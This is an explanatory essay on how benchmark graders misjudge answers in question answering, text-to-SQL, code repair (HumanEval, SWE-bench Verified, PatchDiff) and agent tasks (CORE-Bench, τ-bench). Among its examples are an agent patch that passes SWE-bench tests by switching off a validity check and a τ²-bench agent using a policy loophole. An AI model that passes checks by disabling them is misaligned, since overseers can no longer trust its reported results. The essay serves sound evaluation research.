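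This is much higher than the 13% in EfficientQA, but the figures aren't comparable. SQuAD gives a system the paragraph that contains the answer, so a non-matching answer is often the right phrase with a few words more or fewer. Re-grading did not change the order of the three systems Bulian and colleagues compared, but it nearly eliminated the gap between the top two. Luke led XLNet by 89.76% to 88.60% on exact match. When people graded the answers, it led by 96.76% to 96.67%, which is within the margin of error.

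### When answers became longer

Most of those systems copied their answers from a document or at least kept them short. Language models tend to answer in full sentences, which made exact match far less accurate. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-graded the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, another benchmark of Google searches. They found that 493 of the 1,490 distinct answers were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers. For example, the benchmark accepted "Peking" as a previous name for Beijing but not "Jicheng", an older one.

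| System | Exact match | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |
| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| InstructGPT, without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |

EMDR², which looks up passages before answering, had the best exact-match score of the 12 systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, scored highest under human grading when its prompt included 64 sample questions and answers. Those samples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its human-graded accuracy by only 4.4, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering in the expected format.

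By these figures, exact match also wrongly rejected some systems' answers far more often than others'. It rejected about 82% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt had no examples (1 − 12.6/71.4), compared with 27% of EMDR²'s. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) likewise found that string matching ranked question-answering systems differently from human judges.

One fix is to write each reference as a pattern that covers several phrasings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 older questions whose references were already patterns. Pattern matching underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open. Pattern matching also ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

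Another approach is to use a model to judge whether the answer and the reference are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model, BEM, on their human ratings. Its judgments matched human ratings about 90% of the time on pairs that were not identical, compared with 76% for token F1. BEM also depended less on having several references, since going from one reference to all of them, about three on average, raised a system's F1 by around 7.5 points but its BEM score by only 4.

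BEM was trained on short answers copied from documents, and it did worse on InstructGPT's long ones. Kamalloo and colleagues tested it alongside InstructGPT and GPT-4 as graders. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. But all three also accepted some answers with made-up details. When prompted without examples, InstructGPT had given 86 wrong answers, 47 of which contained claims that the human graders could not trace to any source. Of those 47, BEM accepted 18, GPT-4 9 and InstructGPT 30. As a grader, InstructGPT therefore accepted at least 35% of the wrong answers it had given without examples, and it ranked that system first.

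Researchers now often use stronger language models for this comparison, but the model may still have to treat a single reference as correct. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026), a paper on answering questions from databases, includes a prompt that tells the grader to "focus only on whether the answers match" and not to solve the problem itself. A grader that follows this prompt can accept a correct answer worded differently from the reference, but it will reject a correct answer if the reference is wrong.

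### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from databases. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a system reads a question in ordinary language and writes an SQL query that should return the answer. The benchmark supplies a reference query written by a person. Unlike a sentence, a query can be run, so the grader can compare the results of the two queries as well as their wording.

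Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, compared several ways of grading these queries. The strictest is to compare the text. Take a table of people whose ages are whole numbers, and these two queries:

`SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 34`

`SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 35`

If a column holds only whole numbers, a query for names with values above 34 and a query for names with values of at least 35 return the same names from every possible version of the table. A text comparison would still reject one query if the other were the reference. Spider, a widely used benchmark, had a more forgiving rule that split each query into clauses and ignored their order, but it could not recognise that these two queries are equivalent either.

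The second method is to run both queries on the benchmark's database and compare the results. This accepts any equivalent query, but it may also accept a wrong one. If the table contains only Ana, aged 41, and Ben, aged 36, the query `SELECT name FROM people` returns the same two names as the queries above, even though it has no age condition. Adding a 20-year-old to the table would expose the error.

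The third method is to run the queries on many databases. Zhong and colleagues automatically generated an average of 94 variants of each reference query, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each table layout and kept those that distinguished a variant from its reference when no earlier database had. The resulting test suites averaged 42 databases per query and distinguished more than 99% of the variants from the reference, while Spider's original databases had missed 5%.

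They used these suites to re-grade 21 systems on Spider. If the suites' verdicts are taken as correct, clause matching wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Checking queries by running them on one database wrongly accepted 6.5% on average, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. Near the top of the ranking, clause matching scored one strong system 8 points too low and placed five less accurate systems above it.

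Zhong and colleagues checked by hand 100 queries that the suites had accepted but clause matching had rejected, and all were equivalent to the reference. This supports the suites' acceptances but does not show whether their rejections were right. A query that returns a different result from the reference on any database is not equivalent to it, but may still be a good answer to the question. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database with one column for whether team A won and others for the scores. A query could use either to find the winner, but a random database might record a win for the team with fewer points, and the suite would then reject a query that used the scores if the reference used the win column, or the reverse.

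Missing values cause a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues list `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(state)` as equivalent, but `COUNT(state)` skips rows with no state recorded. The two are equivalent only if every row must have a state, so whoever builds the test databases has to decide whether to allow missing states.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these suites wrongly reject and wrongly accept answers. Two SQL experts judged answers from two systems to 508 reworded Spider questions without knowing how the suite had graded them. They thought that only 36.8% and 36.3% of the rejected answers were wrong, and that 17.7% and 15.1% of the accepted answers were wrong.

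These errors affect the two systems differently because the suite accepted about 86% of the answers from one, XiYan-32B, and 74% of those from the other, Kwai-32B. If the experts' percentages hold for all the answers, then per 100 questions the suite wrongly passed roughly 15 of XiYan-32B's answers and wrongly failed 9. For Kwai-32B, it wrongly passed about 11 and wrongly failed 17. Both systems would then be right about 80% of the time, and grading errors would account for almost all of the 12-point gap between them.

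### When the reference query is wrong

Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of those questions had a defective reference query. Other audits suggest the problem is worse in BIRD, a newer benchmark with more realistic databases. BIRD's official score compares results on one database and counts them as matching if they contain the same rows, regardless of order or repetition.

In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) replaced that check with a formal search. For each generated query that had passed, they looked for a small database, with up to five rows per table, on which the query and the reference would return different results. Scores for ten systems fell by 11 to 14 points. CSC-32B dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

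Those lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. When Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of CSC-32B's newly failed queries, they blamed the system for only 26% and an ambiguous question for 10%. In most of the other cases, the reference was at fault. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The data marks normal results as "-" or "+-", and the reference was meant to exclude both with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats the second part as a separate condition that is always false, so patients marked "+-" stayed in. On BIRD's database, the faulty reference and a correct query happened to return the same birthday, so the looser check passed the correct query, while the stricter one failed it.

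On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official check but differed from the reference under the stricter one. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that agreement among ten systems proves little by itself, but here it was a good way to find references that needed checking.

Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two current benchmarks more thoroughly in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent flagged possible errors, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found problems in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, one of Spider's successors. In one BIRD question about grades 1 to 12, the annotator had used enrolment figures that include kindergarten. To be marked correct on seven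 of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions, an answer had to remove quotation marks from the data, a step the questions never mentioned.

Jin and Zhu then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and re-ran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32.

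Some of the changes in both directions came from a single omission in the reference queries. On five questions, the annotator had forgotten the keyword `DISTINCT`, which makes a query count each item once even if it appears in several rows. CHESS failed those questions under the original references and passed once they were corrected. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left out the same keyword on two of the five and passed under the original references. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a similar mixture in the original Spider, with 183 reference errors on questions its system had failed and 62 on questions it had passed.

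Jin and Zhu's scores changed partly because of better grading and partly because they rewrote 19 of the questions, which gave the systems clearer instructions the second time. In a sample of 100, each question is worth one percentage point. Auditors also differ in what they call an error. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate 15-day manual review of BIRD's full development set that changed 412 questions, or about 27%, which is roughly half the rate Jin and Zhu found in their subset.

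### Comparing the repairs

Most of these repairs reduce one kind of error at the risk of increasing the other.

| Repair | Error it reduces | Error it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Add more references | Wrongful rejection of the alternatives somebody thought to add | Wrongful acceptance, if an added reference is wrong or the score combines fragments of several |
| Normalise before comparing | Wrongful rejection over capitals, punctuation or row order | Wrongful acceptance when one of those details matters |
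| Have a model judge equivalence | Wrongful rejection of different wording | Wrongful acceptance of plausible but invented details |
| Compare results on one database instead of comparing text | Wrongful rejection of differently written queries | Wrongful acceptance of queries that agree by coincidence |
| Compare results on many databases instead of one | Wrongful acceptance by coincidence | Wrongful rejection, if the data is unrealistic or the reference is wrong |

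All the repairs in the table keep the original reference. Correcting it can reduce both errors, as the `DISTINCT` cases show, but somebody has to find the mistake first. Correction doesn't help when a question has two reasonable readings, because a single query can represent only one of them. Zhong and colleagues suggested writing several reference queries for such cases, as translation researchers do.

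Some recent evaluations combine two ways to avoid rejecting valid answers. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) first compares normalised results, then asks a language model whether any remaining differences matter. Of 3,840 responses, 73.5% matched the reference. The model accepted 459 of the 676 responses that ran but did not match, which raised the score to 85.5%. Many of the differences it accepted seem harmless, such as an extra column or weekday names in place of numbers. But nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the 12-point increase could come from correct answers, wrong ones or a mix of both.

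Comparing query results isn't always practical either. *FlinkEval* (2026) covers queries on continuous streams of data, where results keep changing as new data arrives. Comparing two queries fairly would mean replaying the same data to both and deciding when to stop, so the benchmark doesn't report whether their results match. Its main score is the share of queries that a panel of language models passes after seeing the reference query and both queries' output.

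## 2021–2025: code graded by the tests of one accepted fix

A grader can run code instead of comparing its text with a reference, so two correct programs can both pass even if they look nothing alike. HumanEval graded short programming exercises this way in 2021, and SWE-bench did the same for real software projects in 2023. Someone still had to decide which outputs were correct, and SWE-bench took its tests from the same code change as its reference solution.

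### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A test supplies the list [1, 2, 3] and expects [2, 3, 4], so a correct solution passes whether it uses a loop or a single line.

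Until then, researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing it with a reference solution, often using BLEU. Chen, Tworek and colleagues objected that this method cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same thing as the reference. When they calculated BLEU for their own model's answers, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably. They also noted that human developers use tests to judge code.

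Tests work well when a problem permits only one output for each input, as with the list exercise and Csmith's programs. But Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that a problem description may not specify which inputs to expect or how to handle errors, so a capable model can interpret it differently from the person who wrote the tests.

"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" mainly addressed the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong code. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and the paper raised this to 764 by generating new inputs and taking the expected outputs from a reference program. For 83 problems it also added conditions, such as n > 0, and discarded any input that broke them, so that no model would lose marks over a case the task did not cover. On the expanded tests, GPT-4's score fell from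 88.4% to 76.2%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT, which had tied at 73.2%, fell to 64.6% and 63.4% respectively.

Reference programs can safely supply expected outputs only if they are correct, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed this. New tests based on that program's outputs would have failed every correct solution, so Liu, Xia and colleagues first rewrote and tested all the references.

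### How SWE-bench builds a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted the tasks in *SWE-bench* to be closer to the work of professional programmers, who spend much of their time changing large existing programs. They took the tasks from GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a bug report or a feature request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

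The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then split each one into two patches. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other edits became the gold patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference.

They then ran the tests in the edited test files before and after applying the gold patch, and kept only tasks where at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, each with five parts.

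| Part | Where it comes from | Shown to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The bug report or request, with any comments from before work on the fix began | Yes |
| Repository | The project's code just before the merged change | Yes |
| Gold patch | The merged change, without its edits to tests | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that passed both times | No |

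To grade a model, an evaluator applies the model's patch to the old repository, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, typically 51 per task, check that it has not broken anything else. A patch must pass all of them, so one overly strict test is enough to reject it. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

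This procedure does not compare the model's code with the gold patch. Jimenez and colleagues presented this as a strength and wrote that models can produce solutions that "may deviate from the reference PR".

### How details of the gold patch enter the tests

Running the tests before and after applying the gold patch shows that they can distinguish the original program from the patched one, but not whether a different correct fix would pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) traces this to the original purpose of the tests, which was to check one particular patch and not to "discriminate between all potential correct and incorrect solutions". A developer who writes a fix and its tests together can refer to anything from the fix in the tests, and reviewers can see both, but the model has access to neither.

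Jimenez and colleagues anticipated one version of this problem. If the gold patch adds a function and the tests call it by name, a model would have to guess the name. They removed tasks whose first test run produced an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, which Python typically raises when a name does not exist.

This filter doesn't catch tests that depend on other details of a fix. If the gold patch adds a named argument to an existing function, a test that uses the argument will usually raise a `TypeError` instead when run on the unpatched code. If the gold patch adds a warning, a test for that warning fails before the patch because the warning doesn't exist yet. The filter treats such a failure the same as one caused by the bug.

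OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task of this kind from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignores its `copy` argument and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer could reasonably respond by making the argument work. The maintainers decided to phase it out, and their patch made the function display a warning when the argument was used. The hidden test requires that warning and its wording, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The developers chose this wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see. A patch that makes `copy` work would fail, and so would one that phases it out with a differently worded warning.

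The detail can also be something that no user would notice. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example from SWE-rebench, another collection of tasks from GitHub. The issue describes a help message that leaves out one of the program's options. The function `usage()` originally printed this message, but the gold patch made it return the message as text, and the test looks for the missing option in the returned text. A model that was checking the benchmark added the option to the printed message and reported that the help then displayed it correctly, but the patch scored zero.

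### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its risk assessments and suspected that unfair tasks made models look less capable than they were. It hired 93 software developers to review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue text was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

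The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for underspecified issues. In all, the review eliminated 68.3% of the sample. From the roughly 540 tasks left, OpenAI selected 500, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could, and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

The figure of 61.1% partly reflects the decision to let any one reviewer condemn a task. If the three had judged independently and each had flagged a share f of the tasks, then

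1 − (1 − f)³ = 0.611

which gives f = 0.27. Reviewers of the same task probably agreed more often than that, so the share that a typical reviewer flagged was probably somewhere between 27% and 61%. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was likely to be "overzealous" and accepted this in order to be more confident about the tasks it kept.

The 61.1% figure counts tasks, not correct patches, so it doesn't measure the rate of wrongful rejection, r, either. A test might reject one unusual solution but accept the one that nearly every programmer would write. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a separate inspection of SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, which found that only 10% of the issues lacked necessary information such as an exact name or message.

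GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI acknowledged that Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed some impossible tasks.

However, many of the eliminated tasks were possible to solve. If the 500 tasks are typical of the 31.7% that survived the filter, GPT-4o's 33.2% success rate on them accounts for 10.5 of the original 16 percentage points (0.317 × 33.2). The other 5.5 points would then come from the 68.3% that the filter would remove, so GPT-4o was solving about 8% of those tasks (5.5/0.683).

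OpenAI described the 500 tasks as "verified to be non-problematic" and said that Verified replaced both the original benchmark and Lite. It warned that models had probably seen the projects during training, but believed that the remaining tasks were feasible and that scores would now measure ability more accurately. Wu and colleagues report that a later OpenAI audit found tests among the 500 tasks that were tied to a particular implementation.

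Some gaps in the method were visible from the start. OpenAI removed tasks but did not rewrite the tests for those it kept. The reviewers rated only the fail-to-pass tests, although a pass-to-pass test can also reject a valid patch. They were not necessarily familiar with the projects, and they had to imagine the solutions that a test might reject.

### Patches that passed for the wrong reasons

The reviewers could report tests that were too easy to pass, but neither of their two ratings covered this. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among patches from SWE-Agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4. The agent had officially resolved 286 of the original 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. For the 251 of these tasks where logs confirmed that all the tests had passed, three researchers compared the agent's patch with the gold patch.

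| Researchers' judgement | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, by a different method from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |

They blamed weak tests for the 78 patches that were incorrect, incomplete or in a different place, which make up 31.08% of the total. Excluding these and the leaked solutions leaves 91 patches, and 91 out of 2,294 is 3.97%. (The paper also gives 5.49% at one point, which does not match its own table.)

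Weak tests account for less than half of the fall from 12.47% to 3.97%. Part of the fall comes from dropping the 35 passes that had no confirming log, and part from removing the leaked solutions, which may well be correct but are weak evidence of the model's ability. Removing only the 78 patches attributed to weak tests lowers the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

Some of those 78 may also be valid alternatives. A fix that changes a different file can still be correct, since a programmer can often fix a bug either in the function that returns a bad value or in the code that calls it.

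One of the patches that Aleithan and colleagues present as incorrect also looks valid. The task was to let users iterate over Django's ordered set in reverse. Django stores the set's elements as the keys of a dictionary. The researchers objected that the model's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, return the same elements in the same order.

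All 91 patches in the table that the researchers accepted differ from the gold patch, so many alternatives do pass SWE-bench's tests.

### PatchDiff

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They first ran the rest of each project's tests as well, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

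Their main method, PatchDiff, applies differential testing to patches. It works in four steps:

1. It selects up to ten functions that either patch changes or affects, choosing ones that the developers' own tests call directly.
2. It shows a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, it asks the model to repair the test so that it passes with the gold patch.
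4. It runs each successful test 20 times with each patch, to screen out tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Treating every difference as an error would have lowered the agents' scores by 14 to 19 percentage points.

| Agent | Reported score | Excluding patches that failed the project's other tests | Excluding every patch that behaved differently |
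|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the project's tests and the code. They confirmed that 22 (28.6%) were incorrect and 4 were correct. They could not determine whether the other 51 were correct.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point with ordinary coordinates sometimes triggered an error about imaginary numbers. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The model's patch switched the check off in the affected mode, so imaginary coordinates were accepted too, which no reasonable reading of the issue allows. The generated test created a point with imaginary coordinates, and no error appeared.

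A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib was among the 51. Saving a figure to a file caused a crash because the figure contained a link to its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen, and Python could not save the canvas. The model's patch and the gold patch both fix the crash, but after the figure is reloaded, the link is empty with the model's patch, while the canvas remains available with the gold patch. The issue does not specify which should happen. Wang and colleagues note that the model's approach is common practice, but they had no requirement to judge it against.

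They could judge a patch from the issue in only a third of cases. Of those 26 patches, 22 were wrong, so a difference from the gold patch was usually a fault when the issue was clear enough to decide. The other four were correct, and differed either because the gold patch included an unrelated change or because a test used an input for which the program had no defined behaviour. Csmith's designers had excluded that second kind of false alarm by controlling the inputs.

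The estimate of how many passes were undeserved depends heavily on the undecided patches. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are incorrect. Another 23 that PatchDiff missed failed the project's other tests, bringing the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. Wang and colleagues calculate that this inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be 31%. Examining more patches would do little to narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from details missing from the issues.

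Another team might have judged some cases differently. One author made most of the judgements and consulted a second about difficult cases. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers reviewed each of 189 patches for Java programs and agreed unanimously on only 118. Wu and colleagues also describe a comparison that reached firm verdicts, in which generated tests found discrepancies in 16 of 257 Java patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six had been flagged by mistake.

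In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a more limited use of the gold patch. A language model writes tests from the task description, and the gold patch serves only to confirm that a correct program can pass them. A second model then rejects any test that requires behavior the description does not specify. The Matplotlib patch would probably pass under this method, because the description does not mention the canvas after reloading. On Verified, the method rejected 61 of 805 passing runs (7.6%), compared with the 29.6% that PatchDiff flagged, although the runs came from a much newer model.

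Yao and colleagues assume that a benchmark's existing tests check nothing beyond what the task requires. The scikit-learn test violates this assumption because it requires a particular warning that the task does not. Their method cannot correct the resulting error because, like *SWE-Bench+* and PatchDiff, it examines only patches that have already passed the tests. A patch that made `copy` work would have failed, so none of these audits would have examined it.

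## 2025–2026: agents graded on one expected result

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, search files or change records. Its scaffold is the program that supplies the tools and returns their results to the model. SWE-bench grades an agent's code with hidden tests, but many tasks produce no code to test. Graders for these tasks usually compare the outcome with one expected result. This may be a recorded value, such as the number the agent should report, or an end state, such as what a database should contain when the agent stops.

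Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to illustrate an end state. The agent may tell a customer that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic advises against requiring particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Grading only the result allows for unusual routes to the expected answer, but it can still fail an agent that reaches a different correct answer.

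### CORE-Bench and its prediction interval

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested whether agents can reproduce published results from the papers' code and data. They took 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code that others can run, and kept 45 of them for testing. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets only the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten rounds of training. The agent fails the task if any answer is wrong.

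Some programs give slightly different results from run to run, so a single recorded value would be an unfair reference. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time.

Call the three results x₁, x₂ and x₃, their mean m and their sample standard deviation s, where

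s² = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + (x₃ − m)²] / 2

Assume that results vary independently and follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A fourth run will differ from m for two reasons. The run itself varies, which contributes σ², and m is only an estimate from three runs, which contributes σ²/3. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/3). Nobody knows σ, so the calculation uses s instead and allows for the extra uncertainty with Student's t-distribution. With three runs, the multiplier that leaves 2.5% in each tail is 4.303, and the interval is

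m ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 4.97s

If the runs give accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, then m is 0.81, s is 0.01 and the interval runs from 0.760 to 0.860. That is wide enough to pass an agent that made a small mistake and reported 0.77. If all three runs give the same value, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to that value, so any other number fails, however close it is.

Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so the grader usually checked numerical answers against a single value. Anthropic mentions an answer of "96.12" that failed because the expected value was "96.124991…".

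Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that numerical output needs a tolerance. The interval is a partial one, because it covers only how much a result varies from run to run. Rounding or a newer version of a software library can also change the last few digits, and repeating the same program on the same software doesn't show either effect.

Code can produce the same result three times and still vary from run to run. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the CORE-Bench team, describes a question whose answer was the same in all three runs. Several agents later failed it without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a program gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, three runs will agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37.

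Nadgir and colleagues' corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, widens the interval by the default tolerance of a standard Python function, about one part in 100,000. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded. Neither change would make the answer 96.12 pass. It differs from 96.124991 by about 0.005, five times the tolerance, and the rounding change doesn't apply because the agent's answer had fewer digits than the reference. Whether 96.12 should pass depends on how much precision the question asks for.

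### From 42% to 95%

In December 2025, CORE-Bench's developers declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard had risen from 42% to 95% within about a week, for two separate reasons.

| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% | |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% | +36 points |
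| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | +17 points |

The larger gain came from changing the scaffold. The developers had used CORE-Agent, which they built to work with any model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's scaffold, and sent the developers his results and a list of grading errors. Anthropic's guide gives only the combined rise from 42% to 95%, so a reader could easily credit too much of it to better grading. For the older Claude Opus 4.1, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered the score from 51% to 42%.

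The announcement's heading refers to grading errors in nine tasks, but its text refers to eight. The developers re-graded eight answers as correct and removed a ninth task because its code downloads a dataset that is no longer online. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists scores of 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44, a net gain of seven passes rather than eight. The difference would be explained if the removed task had originally passed (34 + 8 = 42), or if only seven of the eight re-graded answers had originally failed.

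Strict intervals caused only some of these errors. The developers attributed others to underspecified tasks, where the grader marked a valid interpretation wrong. Among the examples Nadgir and colleagues give from their later review, one question asks for the colour of the line with the highest peak on a certain measure, but the paper's code draws two plots of that measure in different colours. Another asks for a p-value, but the code produces three. Version 1.1 accepts either colour and any of the three p-values.

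Such errors had little effect on scores while agents were weak. The best agent in 2024 scored 21%, and many attempts ended with the agent stuck installing software. Opus 4.5's seven extra passes out of 42 suggest the grader had wrongly rejected about one in six correct results. At that rate, strict grading lowers the score by 4 points for an agent that truly succeeds on 24% of tasks and by 16 points for one that succeeds on 96%.

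The corrected score may be too high, because the developers looked for errors among the failures, and correcting those can only raise a score. Nadgir and colleagues also examined passes. They found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks: seven in the grading, four that made the task unsolvable, three in the wording of a question and one in the reference answer. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the result. One, for instance, asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

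The scaffold's 36-point gain is uncertain for a different reason. Both scores came from the uncorrected grader, and the developers published a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. On version 1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. But version 1.1 has different tasks, and the two scaffolds ran with different time limits and reasoning settings, so the smaller gap can't be used to work out how much of the original gap came from grading.

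### τ-bench and the final database

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer service agents. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes them, and must follow a written company policy. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original version. For each task, the designers recorded a set of actions that solves it, and the grader compares the agent's final database with the one those actions produce. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's replies.

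The 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom setting in which the customer can also use tools. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes tasks that combine small actions, such as switching on mobile data, each of which makes a change that a program can check.

Comparing databases works well if the request and the policy together allow only one final state. *SABER* (2025), which includes an audit of τ-bench, reports that some requests allow more than one. In one example, a customer asks to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. Charging any of them would satisfy the instruction as written, but each charge leaves the database in a different state, and only one of those states matches the reference.

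### A permitted route that the benchmark did not expect

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 solved a τ²-bench flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the solution as a failure, although Anthropic considers it better for the customer than the expected one.

A simplified version shows why the case is hard to judge. Suppose an airline does not allow flight changes on its cheapest tickets, but lets passengers pay to upgrade to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. A customer with the cheapest ticket asks to fly two days later. In the reference solution, the agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. Instead, the agent being tested explains the cost, gets the customer's agreement, upgrades the ticket and then moves the flight. The final database now contains a different cabin, a different date and a new payment, so the comparison fails.

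If the written policy is the specification, the agent found a valid alternative. It took only permitted actions, the customer got the flight, and the airline was paid for the upgrade. On this reading, the grader wrongly rejected a better solution than the one its designers had thought of.

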